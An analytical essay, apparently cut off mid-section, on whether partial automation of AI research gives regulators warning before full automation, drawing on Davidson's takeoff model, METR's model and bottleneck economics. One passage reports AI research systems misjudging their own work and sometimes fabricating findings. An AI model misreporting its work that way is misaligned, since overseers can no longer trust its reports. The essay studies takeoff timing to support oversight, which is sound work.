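# Does partial automation of AI research give advance warning of full automation?

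## What is being automated, and what would count as a warning

AI research, which people in the industry usually call AI R&D, is the work of making AI systems better: choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments, judging the results and training new models. For most of the field's history, people did nearly all of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies that build the most capable language models (programs that generate text and computer code) now give a growing part of this work to the models, and they intend to go further. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to build an automated AI researcher, and its target date is March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

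If AI systems end up doing all of AI research, progress could become very fast and people would be much less involved in it. Laboratories, regulators and verification bodies (organisations that check whether developers keep to a rule or an agreement) could use the period of partial automation to prepare, provided it lasts long enough and they can see it happening. People who argue about this often mean different things by the same words. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Participants kept misunderstanding one another because they had different ideas of how automation proceeds.

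### One research project, from idea to result

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn mathematics faster if its training examples ran from easy to hard instead of in random order. She first decides whether this question deserves her time and the company's computing power ahead of dozens of others. She then designs an experiment, choosing the size of the model, the examples, what to compare, and how big a difference would count as a gain. Somebody writes the code that sorts the examples and trains two models, one on each ordering. Somebody runs it, either by starting a program for a small test or by spreading the work over many machines and watching for failures for a large one. The researcher then checks whether the sorted examples really helped or a bug leaked test questions into the training data. Finally, she decides whether to drop the idea, test it again at a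 larger scale, or use it in the company's next big training run.

AI systems took over the middle of this chain first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that their share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Researchers also increasingly have AI systems write the tests and check the code (Clark, 2026, *Automating AI Research*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, matches or exceeds skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment but has large gaps in its judgement when it has to choose goals. So an AI system can carry out the sorting test once somebody has specified it, but it is still mostly the researcher who decides that the test is worth doing.

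AI has also made some progress at the two ends of the research process, choosing ideas and interpreting results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), in some cases more accurately than human experts. Choosing between two given ideas is a narrower skill than coming up with one. When interpreting results, AI systems draw graphs and spot patterns across runs, but they also make implementation errors, misjudge their own work and sometimes fabricate findings. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) therefore insists on human verification even when the code runs and the write-up is fluent. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's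 research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Lu, Lu, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that already runs the whole chain of research. It proposes a research problem and a method, then explores many variants of the experiment in parallel. For each variant, a language model writes a plan and the code. The system runs that code for at most an hour, a different model criticises it, and a model that can read images comments on the graphs. The system then marks the variant as buggy or not and creates further variants from it. One resulting paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be somewhat laxer than in the main programme. Since some AI system now does every step at some standard, the steps can't be divided into those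 done by machines and those done by people. They differ in how good the work is and how much of it a person has to check.

The order follows from how quickly the work can be checked. A program passes or fails its tests within minutes, so developers can easily train and correct an AI system on coding, but it may take a year to learn whether a research question deserved a month of computing power. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks from easiest to hardest: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the last two, and they warn that data on these harder tasks may not appear until shortly before AI systems can do everything.

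### Three meanings of the share automated

The share automated is the fraction of AI research that AI systems do in place of people. It can mean the share of tasks AI systems could do, the share they actually do, or the share of a laboratory's output they produce. The same laboratory can score very differently on each.

A hypothetical laboratory's research consists of 100 recurring tasks, each of which used to take a person the same number of hours. AI systems could do 80 of these to the standard the laboratory needs, but the staff hand over only 50. For the other 30, they lack permission to let an AI system act alone, distrust the results, or have not changed their habits. Over six months, the laboratory builds 20 improvements into its next model. Its managers trace each one to the work that produced it and credit four to AI systems and sixteen to people, because the 50 tasks handed over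 were mostly routine. The laboratory can therefore correctly be described as 80% automated by capability, 50% by use, or 20% by output.

That ranking depends on how output is measured. If the managers had counted lines of code, the output share might have been the highest. Published figures also vary by measure. Alongside the 80% figure for code, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its AI research work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. The 80% figure therefore does not mean that only a fifth of the laboratory's work is left for people.

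The choice also affects how early a warning could come. Companies adopt an ability only after it exists, so the share of research AI *could* do rises before the share it does. But estimates of what AI could do rest largely on benchmarks, and real research has vaguer goals, longer projects and messier feedback than any benchmark. Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue that rising scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is. Figures on actual use avoid that problem but arrive later.

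The list of research tasks also changes as AI systems do more of them. When AI systems write most of the code, somebody has to review it, and human review has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Work that used to take up a small part of the week now takes up a large part, and people may find new kinds of work that research needs and AI cannot yet do. Toner and colleagues call this the "expanding pie". If the pie grows fast enough, the automated share of research work can stay flat while AI systems do more every month.

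### When is automation full?

Definitions of full automation vary considerably in strictness. Toner and colleagues define it as AI systems driving the entire process of AI research. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has described a future in which each version of Claude builds the next one without human involvement. OpenAI also has an intermediate goal, a "research intern" that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said in September 2026 that it had reached this goal. People still decide what needs doing, so such an intern counts as partial automation.

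Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster and former senior adviser at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, offered a more testable definition of full automation in her January 2026 predictions. AI research at the leading AI company is fully automated if firing all its technical staff would slow its technical progress by less than 25%. She calls the threshold pretty arbitrary, and it leaves some room for people. She imagines researchers setting broad goals, each worth many person-years of work, for teams of thousands of AI agents that carry out the experiments themselves.

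A later post on her blog *Planned Obsolescence*, subtitled *What can AI do on its own, and when?*, places this threshold on a longer scale. She uses farming as a comparison. Tractors and combine harvesters greatly raise yields, but if every person stopped farming, output would fall by 100% because the machines would stand idle. *Adequacy* is the first point at which removing the people would cut output by less than 100%, so the machines can just barely keep going alone. *Parity* comes when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people would. *Supremacy* comes after that, when removing the people would speed progress up, as it does in chess.

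The two losses that define parity need not add up to 100%, since people and machines make each other more productive. For example, a laboratory could lose 85% of its pace without its AI systems and 70% without its people. It would have passed parity but still be far from the 25% line. Cotra describes her full automation as somewhat better than parity, which may well be right as a forecast, but the definitions don't guarantee that the two milestones are close together.

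These distinctions change the dates. Cotra says that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Her best guess in the later post was adequacy within a couple of years (she would not be completely shocked if it had already happened), parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year. In January she had given full automation a 10% chance by the end of 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* reports that on 5 March she wrote that she had underestimated AI capabilities.

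Cotra's test is the most useful for judging a warning because it concerns what would happen without the people, rather than how much code or how many papers the machines produce. Full automation is the point at which removing the people would barely slow AI research, with a loss of 25% as the working figure. No company is going to fire its researchers to run this test. Adequacy is even harder to notice, since nobody would hand research over to AI systems when they could only just manage it. Both insiders and outsiders will have to infer the two milestones from indirect signs.

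### Why the time before full automation matters

After full automation, AI research could move too fast for ordinary policymaking. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate how large an AI workforce a single company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10¹³ tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). On one benchmark of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could produce 20 million researcher-days of work per day. Allowing for a tenfold error either way in the tokens needed gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand researchers the leading companies employ now. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI systems would cost about as much to run as today's, and a factor of ten either way seems a fairly narrow margin for error in that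 assumption.

Having a thousand times as many researchers would speed up progress by less than a thousand times, because they would share the same computers for experiments and good ideas get harder to find. Even so, the same paper calculates that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if recent estimates of how much progress research effort produces keep holding and nothing else gets in the way. At that pace, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, so the paper concludes that governments must prepare them in advance. Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the non-profit Forethought, similarly told Transformer for *When AI starts writing itself* that going slowly matters most in the period when the most extreme risks emerge.

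This may understate the time left afterwards. An AI system that excels at AI research might still need new data and slow trial and error before it could do much in biology or manufacturing, and some participants in the Georgetown workshop expected such a lag. The lag could give governments time to act on the effects outside the laboratory, but it would help less with oversight of the research itself, because people would already have largely stopped taking part in it.

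### Ramp, warning time and response time

The ramp is the period in which the share automated rises from a stated starting level to full automation. The starting level needs stating, because a ramp that begins when AI systems do 10% of the tasks is longer than one that begins at 50%. Nobody can respond to a ramp before noticing it, and so the quantity that matters is shorter:

*warning time = length of the ramp − delay before decision makers see the signal and believe it*

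Warning time is useful only if it exceeds the response time, which runs from the decision to act until the measure is in force. Suppose the ramp from half of tasks automated in practice to full automation takes 36 months. If the company publishes its figures after nine months and regulators take another nine to accept them, eighteen months of warning remain. A delay of 36 months or more would leave none. Eighteen months is enough for a laboratory that needs two months to tighten its internal controls, but not for a legislature that needs thirty months to pass a law.

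Disbelief may use up more of the period of partial automation than secrecy does. Toner and colleagues found two clusters of opinion at their workshop, one expecting rapid progress to extremely advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that levels off. Each could explain away evidence for the other's view. For example, when AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, one side saw a limit on general intelligence, while the other blamed poor software tools that would soon be fixed. A rise in the share of AI research that is automated is just as ambiguous, because it would happen in the early years of either future. A government that treats the rise as proof of rapid progress may spend heavily preparing for full automation that never comes, while one that waits for experts to agree may wait until the period of partial automation is over.

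How much warning to expect depends mostly on how gradually AI research is automated. One view is that the process takes years, because research tasks vary widely in difficulty and each new generation of models can do some that the last could not. Full automation requires even the hardest tasks, so on this view a long period of visible, partial automation has to come first. Davidson built a quantitative model of this reasoning, in which growing computing power raises the share of tasks that are automated. The record so far gives the view some support. The rise in machine-written code at Anthropic took well over a year, and the company published the figures while people still made the important research decisions.

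The opposing view is that the last step to full automation comes abruptly. As long as one essential task needs a person, research can go no faster than that person, however many other tasks AI has taken over. Once AI can do that task too, the whole research process can run at machine speed. Better AI systems would also help build their successors, which would shorten the time to full automation. This could all happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Cotra and Piper argue in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a laboratory whose AI can fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000 times and might develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. If they are right, a laboratory with 80% of its tasks automated could be two years or two months from full automation, and an observer who relies on the speed of research to tell which will find out too late to act.

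## How compute-centric models produce a ramp of years

The expectation of a ramp lasting years rests largely on compute-centric models, in which the effective compute used to train an AI system (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) determines what it can do. Davidson (2023) built a detailed one for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Cognitive tasks here are any work that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, which includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the turning of the wrench. Later models share this structure. *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy, also links growing compute and better algorithms to a widening set of tasks that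 AI can perform, and describes this as AI researchers' standard way of thinking about automation.

### Ranking tasks by the compute they need

Davidson's model ranks tasks by how much effective compute it takes to train an AI system that can do them. He measures this in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps), assuming 2020 algorithms. His best guess is that training AI to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10³² FLOP, and training it to do all of them would take 10³⁶. The effective-compute gap between the two is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude.

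Davidson weights each task in these percentages by what people earned from doing it in 2020. He counts a task as automated only if organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority, and only if there is enough computing power to replace everybody who does it. The percentages therefore measure how much AI could automate. He expects actual use to lag only a little behind this in AI research, where there are no distrustful customers and fewer regulations.

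The evidence for four orders of magnitude is thin, and he says so. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Among humans, a 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points. Extrapolating from this "heroically", as he puts it, he gets a gap of one or two orders. The gap would exceed five orders if the hardest tasks require training in which the model works on each example for months instead of seconds. He settles on four and considers anything from one to eight plausible.

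One reviewer of the draft, whose answers appear in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, thought much of this evidence measured the wrong thing. The gap runs from the tasks that are easiest for machines to those that are hardest for them, while IQ and brain size reflect how hard tasks are for people. AI systems had already passed the best humans in some domains before they could do anything useful in others. The reviewer would therefore treat the brain figures as lower bounds and take the highest lower bound instead of averaging them. That seems logically right to me, and it suggests a wider gap and a longer ramp.

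Davidson also gives a reason the ramp could be shorter. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post about the draft, he notes that it is hard to automate only part of a job, because the tasks interlock and one person holds the context for all of them. Companies normally take decades to reorganise work around a new technology. If they have only a few years, AI that can usefully do a fifth of a job may need to be nearly as capable as AI that can do all of it. This argument has not fit AI research well so far, because companies could hand over most of the coding separately from the rest of the work.

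### What closes the gap

Three things multiply together to give the effective compute of the largest training run:

*effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × computations per dollar × dollars spent*

Because they multiply, their growth rates add. The length of the ramp is then roughly a distance divided by a speed:

*ramp in years ≈ gap in orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year*

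Davidson first estimates the speed of progress from human effort alone. He assumes that investment jumps at "wake-up", when AI could automate about 6% of the economy's tasks. After that, world spending on AI computation doubles roughly every three years. The fraction of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run also triples each year until it reaches a cap. Davidson uses past data to estimate the returns to hardware and algorithm research, which matter most near the end of the ramp. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computations per dollar. For algorithms, the figure is 1.25 doublings of efficiency. If cumulative spending on algorithms grows by 25% a year, their efficiency grows by 1.25 × 25%, or about 31%, and doubles roughly every 2.2 years.

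Together these raise effective compute about fivefold a year at first, and about 2.5-fold a year once the fraction of chips given to one training run can grow no further. At these rates, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years to close. A gap of two orders takes only two to three years, less than half as long, because increasing that fraction can cover a whole order of magnitude by itself.

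In these models, as AI systems take over research tasks, chips and algorithms improve faster, the next training run is larger, and the resulting system can do more tasks. Automation also makes the economy grow, which leaves more money for chips. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* represents this with three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, and the output of one time step determines the inputs of the next. Tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the gains. In his post, Davidson guesses that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research speeds it up by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by about 1.8.

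| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Human effort only, simple arithmetic | 8 |
| Human effort only, with more bottlenecks modelled | 12 |
| Automated labour added, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 3 |

Automated labour cuts the ramp from twelve years to five. The further fall to three years has less to do with AI. Davidson drew the inputs at random from the ranges he thought plausible, and threw out combinations implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This removed many combinations with a wide gap, so the median gap in the remaining runs was 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of four. The runs also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

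The report's abstract gives a best-guess gap of 10,000-fold and a median ramp of three years, but the three-year ramp corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold, which implies growth of about 12.6-fold a year. The run that crosses a 10,000-fold gap takes five years, or about 6.3-fold a year. At that pace, a 100-fold gap would take 2.5 years and a million-fold gap 7.5. Combining the abstract's two figures would overstate the pace at about 21.5-fold a year and shorten those times to 1.5 and 4.5 years.

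Assuming a constant pace is a simplification, because progress speeds up as full automation approaches. In the median figures from the simulations, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and about every ten weeks when it is one year away. Someone who assumed that the early pace would continue would therefore expect full automation much later than the model predicts.

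### One clock for the economy, another for AI research

The three-year median is for tasks across the whole economy. Davidson also estimated the time for AI research alone, from when AI could automate 20% of its tasks to when it could automate all of them. For his personal probabilities, he adjusted the simulation results for things the model leaves out and assumed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100.

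| Length of the ramp from 20% to 100% | Whole economy | AI research alone |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

These are judgements from 2023, and he described them as "not robust" and still in flux.

The ramp for AI research is longer than the ramp for the whole economy because it starts earlier. Davidson expects AI research to be easier to automate than most work, since it involves a lot of code and little handling of physical things. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it might already do 40% or more of the tasks in AI research and be speeding up its own development. Progress is therefore already fast when the economy's ramp begins, while the ramp for AI research includes the slower years before that, when people are still doing most of the work.

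The ramp for AI research is also less sensitive than the ramp for the economy to one of the model's most uncertain inputs, the training compute required for full automation. Davidson reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶. The median ramp for the economy fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, but the one for AI research fell only from 4.3 to 3.7.

For a regulator, the short end of the range matters more than the median. The report's table of his beliefs gives a 10% chance that the ramp for AI research lasts less than a year and a 20% chance that it lasts less than two. If decision makers need eighteen months to see and believe the signal, as in the earlier example, they would have no warning time in roughly one case in seven. The risk is greater if the signal they are waiting for comes at 50% automation instead of 20%. There is also no obvious way to tell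 when the ramp has started. The full *Takeoff speeds report* says that most of the shares in the model are not straightforward to measure.

### A simpler model of AI research alone

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a model in February 2026 that leaves out the wider economy. Thomas Kwa described it in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, after about fifteen hours of work. His model has eight parameters and was meant as an alternative to the AI Futures Model, which has 33. One of those 33, on whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date at which AI automates all coding from 2028 to 2049.

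The share automated follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, steepest in the middle and slow again near the top:

*share automated ÷ share left to people = (effective compute ÷ effective compute at the 50% mark)^v*

The exponent *v* says how readily better AI turns into more automation. If it is high, a modest gain in effective compute automates many more tasks. A second equation gives the growth of algorithmic efficiency:

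*yearly growth rate = (researchers ÷ share left to people)^α × compute^ζ ÷ efficiency^β*

The first term rises with automation because researchers concentrate on the tasks that remain. The second is the computing power available for research. The last represents how further gains become harder to find as algorithms improve.

Kwa calls his inputs "basically educated guesses". He puts the share of AI research automated in January 2026 at 25% to 50%, with algorithmic efficiency growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold. He assumes that the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, and that compute growth also slows after 2029. Fivefold growth means efficiency doubles about every five months. Davidson had assumed a doubling time of more than two years for the period after wake-up, and called his reading of the historical data conservative.

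The median date for 99% automation is 2032, and most of the 40 sample trajectories get there by the early to mid 2030s. The median run therefore takes roughly six and a half years to go from the starting share of 25–50% to 99%. Going from 50% to 99% raises the ratio of automated to remaining tasks from 1 to 99, which requires effective compute to grow about 1,000-fold at the fast end of Kwa's range for *v* and about 240 million-fold at the slow end. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), this would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years, and about five years in the middle of the range. These figures are rough because the model does not hold that growth rate constant.

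Automated labour contributes much less to research in this model than in Davidson's. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets a hundred times as many researchers, but with a middling value of α this raises research output only about 2.6-fold. Growth in compute contributes more. Kwa also chose several assumptions that lengthen the ramp, including that AI never automates every task and that more work on one task cannot make up for too little on another. In his equations, research would stop without human researchers even at 99% automation, so that level falls short of full automation as defined earlier.

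He puts little weight on the exact date. Automation would reach 99% after 2036 only if *v* were low and returns diminished steeply, or if compute and the number of researchers stopped growing and no one found a new way to use them.

### How the hard tasks are spread

Both models assume that ability rises smoothly with effective compute and that the remaining tasks are spread along the way to full automation in a regular pattern. Davidson set requirements for AI that can do 20% and 100% of tasks and interpolated between them. In the model's code, the 50% mark lies three-sevenths of the way through the gap, counted in orders of magnitude, with straight lines on either side. The tasks are therefore spread almost evenly. METR's S-curve puts a long tail of hard tasks at the end. The difference is easiest to see if effective compute grows 13-fold a year in both, with Davidson's gap at four orders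 of magnitude and *v* in the middle of METR's range:

| Stretch of the ramp | Years on Davidson's curve | Years on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% to 90% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.4 | 2.7 |

The two curves are almost identical up to the halfway point. After 90%, less than five months remain on one and nearly three years on the other. The earliest data will come from the first half of the ramp, so an observer could not use it to determine which curve AI research is on.

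The case for the S-curve is that each step of progress should automate a constant fraction of the remaining work, so the last few per cent always take a while. METR also calls it the easiest curve to choose. It could be wrong in either direction. Suppose AI systems can do 40% of research tasks, and nearly all the others depend on one skill the systems lack, such as judging which result to trust. The share would stay near 40% until a model had that skill, then jump towards 100%. The ramp might last just as long as on the S-curve, but the share would barely change for most of that time.

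Davidson's spacing also has an odd side effect, because the code derives the requirements for the easiest tasks from the same gap as those for the hardest. If one assumes the last tasks are a thousand times harder than previously thought but leaves the 20% mark where it was, AI that can do 10% of tasks needs about a quarter as much compute to train. The investment surge then comes about two and a half years earlier, though there is no reason the real world should work this way.

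The models also assume that progress is smooth. Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress around the human range, and he raised his probability of a ramp shorter than a year partly to allow for such a jump. The reviewer of his draft thought abrupt progress more likely, noting that getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step had already improved results in a way that measures of algorithmic efficiency don't capture. The reviewer thought another such trick might carry AI "over the finish line" within a few years.

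The reviewer had a more technical objection to multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency, which assumes that a better algorithm is worth the same multiple at every scale. In experiments from 2021, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a larger advantage over an older type of network as compute increased. The reviewer extended that result from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP and calculated that a fixed multiple would understate the gain about 150-fold. That is more than two of the four orders of magnitude in Davidson's gap, from a single change of design. An extrapolation across twelve orders of magnitude is a weak basis for an exact figure, but it shows how the gap could close faster than past efficiency gains suggest.

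### Missing inputs and Davidson's replies

Critics raised five further objections in 2023, all of them reasons to expect full automation later than the model predicts. A delay would give more warning only if it came after AI reaches the 20% mark, because an earlier delay would postpone the whole ramp without making it longer.

The first concerns data, which the model leaves out. Machine-generated text may pollute the internet, and lawsuits, unions and publishers may keep good material out of training sets. Davidson agreed with the direction of this argument but thought synthetic data might be better than random text from the internet.

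A second objection is that more compute cannot give 2020-style models the ability to reason abstractly about unfamiliar situations, so further progress will require new ideas. He replied that abstraction may come with scale, but granted that full automation might need new algorithms, such as for memory, and that this could cause a significant delay. The objection was based on the failures of models from 2022 and 2023, and AI systems have since carried out whole research projects, though unevenly. If progress does stall until somebody has the missing idea, the ramp will be long but may end suddenly, which makes it less useful as a warning.

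The critics also thought the model exaggerated economic growth. Companies may adopt AI that is cheaper than people but less productive, and a task makes up a smaller part of the economy once it is automated. Less growth leaves less money for chips and research. Davidson accepted that his growth assumptions were "aggressive and unrealistic" but doubted that they affected the results much, because the fraction of the economy invested in AI matters more than the economy's size. A delay to the investment surge would matter a good deal. METR's model avoids this dispute by taking compute growth as given.

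Another dispute is about how much progress additional research effort produces. Twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress, since they duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. The model therefore raises research effort to a power of 0.7, so that doubling the effort yields about 62% more output. Cutting the exponent to 0.1, an extreme value at which doubling the effort yields only 7% more, delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 with the best-guess inputs. Davidson allowed that the penalty might be larger than he assumed, but pointed out that extra human researchers tend to be less able than the first ones, while extra copies of an AI system are just as able. A company could also run fewer copies at higher speed, which helps most when work is hard to divide.

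The last objection is that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut off the most advanced chips and set progress back by about 20 months. Davidson did not address this in his reply. Such a shock during the ramp would add warning time, but governments would also be dealing with a war.

Past data can do little to settle these disagreements. The reviewer of Davidson's draft suggested starting the model in 2012 and checking its predictions for the following decade, but admitted that the model's inputs had probably been chosen with that decade in mind. METR's model would be even harder to check this way. Kwa wrote that testing it on earlier years is probably not feasible, because there was hardly any automation of AI research before 2025.

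## Why the share automated rises long before research speeds up

Davidson's and METR's models predict when AI systems will be able to do a given share of AI research. But the speed of research stays fairly close to its old level while that share rises, and most of the gain comes when the last tasks are automated. The reason is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine.

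### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a research project takes 100 days of work and AI systems take over tasks that used to fill 80 of them. If AI does those tasks ten times faster, they now take eight days. The other 20 days are unchanged, so the project takes 28 days and research runs about 3.6 times faster. More generally, if a fraction *f* of the work goes *s* times faster:

*speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)*

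Here *f* is the fraction of the original research time spent on the tasks now automated, and 1 − *f* is the fraction people still need. As the machines get faster, the time they take, *f* ÷ *s*, approaches zero, so the overall speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *f*).

| Share of the work automated | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
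| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Faster AI makes little difference while people still do half the work. Replacing a system that is ten times faster than a person with an infinitely fast one raises the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to 2. At 20% and 40% automation, the formula gives speed-ups of at most 1.25 and 1.7, close to Davidson's guesses. But if AI is 100 times faster than people, automating the last 1% of the work doubles the pace of research.

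The human share, 1 − *f*, includes time people spend checking AI output. If an AI system writes a program in five minutes and an engineer needs a day to make sure it is right, that day counts towards the human share.

### Watching the tasks or watching the pace

In a simple example, the automated share of AI research rises steadily from zero to 100% over five years, by ten percentage points every six months, and AI does its share 100 times as fast as people would. After two and a half years, AI does half the work and research runs twice as fast as at the start. The speed-up reaches 4.8 times after four years, 9.2 times after four and a half, and 100 times after five.

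A regulator who acts when half the tasks are automated has 30 months before full automation. One who waits until research runs five times faster has less than a year, and one who waits for a tenfold speed-up has five and a half months. The share of tasks automated rises steadily throughout, but the end of that rise seems abrupt to anyone who looks only at results.

Even a doubling at the halfway point would be hard for outsiders to attribute to automation, because they mostly see finished models, which also improve when companies buy more chips and hire more people. Early AI help is also likely to be slower than in this example, once the time for prompting, checking and correcting it is included.

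The final speedup looks more abrupt if the hardest tasks are automated quickly. Going from 90% to 99% automation raises the formula's ceiling on the speedup from 10x to 100x. That step takes only months with Davidson's spacing of tasks but years on METR's curve, which would give someone watching the pace of research time to notice.

### Moving people and replacing one task with another

The formula assumes that people spend the time they save on the tasks AI cannot do. That is easy for a researcher who does everything herself but harder for a laboratory of specialists. Suppose 100 people each do an equal part of the work and AI takes over the parts of 50 of them. If all 50 can move to the remaining tasks, those tasks get twice as many people and research runs twice as fast. If only 25 can move, research runs 1.5 times as fast. If nobody can, research goes no faster and the laboratory only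 saves on salaries. Software engineers could probably learn to review AI-written code fairly quickly, but they might not be good at choosing research directions.

The formula also assumes that every project needs the tasks in fixed proportions. But a laboratory with unlimited free coding might test twenty versions of an idea instead of asking a senior researcher to pick the best. Economists measure this flexibility by the *elasticity of substitution*. At zero, the proportions are fixed, and extra coding is useless without extra judgement. Between zero and one, more of one task can partly make up for a shortage of another, but the scarce task still limits total output. Above one, enough of the abundant task can make up for any shortage.

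For example, if the elasticity is 0.5, the laboratory's output is the harmonic mean of the work done on each task (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal). At first each task gets one unit of work, and output is 1. AI then supplies unlimited work on half the tasks, so their reciprocals fall to zero. If the people who did those tasks move to the other half, each remaining task gets two units of work, with a reciprocal of ½. The average reciprocal across all tasks is then ¼, so output is 4, twice what the formula predicts.

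| Half the tasks automated, with unlimited AI labour | People stay where they are | People move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions (elasticity 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Partial substitution (elasticity 0.5) | 2 | 4 |

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the general ceiling when people can move freely and the elasticity, σ, is below one:

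*highest possible speed-up = (1 ÷ (1 − f))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))*

When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is zero, this is the bottleneck formula with infinitely fast AI. With 90% of tasks automated, raising σ from zero to 0.5 raises the ceiling on the speedup from 10 times to 100 times. Economic models of AI usually use a σ between 0.5 and 0.67, but these values come largely from how capital and labour replace each other across the economy, which is weak evidence about tasks inside an AI laboratory.

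No laboratory has unlimited AI labour, and that limit matters more when tasks can replace one another. In Tadepalli's model, research capacity cannot exceed the sum of human and AI labour. If AI supplies ten times as much labour as the staff and σ is 0.5, capacity rises 3.6-fold at 50% automation, 9.6-fold at 80% and 11-fold at 90%, then stops rising. In this case, most of the acceleration comes well before full automation, so the pace of research gives much better warning than the bottleneck formula implies.

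The claim that research speeds up late depends on tasks being hard to substitute for one another, and nobody has measured this directly for AI research. Tadepalli gives a reason to doubt that quantity can replace quality. Standard growth models add all research effort into a single total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That seems implausible. If the last human tasks need exceptional judgement, their elasticity of substitution with other tasks may be low even if the average elasticity is not.

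### Computing power for experiments

Research also needs computing power to test ideas. If a laboratory's chips are already busy, writing experiments faster only makes the queue longer. If experiments that cannot be shortened take up 30% of a project's time, research would speed up at most 3.3-fold even if AI did all the human work instantly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing power for experiments, for running AI workers and for training new models as separate bottlenecks, alongside human labour, whereas Tadepalli's model leaves experiments out.

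Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far researchers and computing power can replace each other. Better researchers might need fewer experiments because they choose and design them more carefully, but they eventually have to test each idea at a scale that uses a lot of computing power. The study has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how much more computing power the companies used per employee as wages rose relative to the price of computing power.

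The baseline estimate counts raw computing power. Its price fell so sharply relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it, that its share of their spending grew. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, meaning that when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies use about 2.6% more computing power per employee. At that elasticity, having plenty of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

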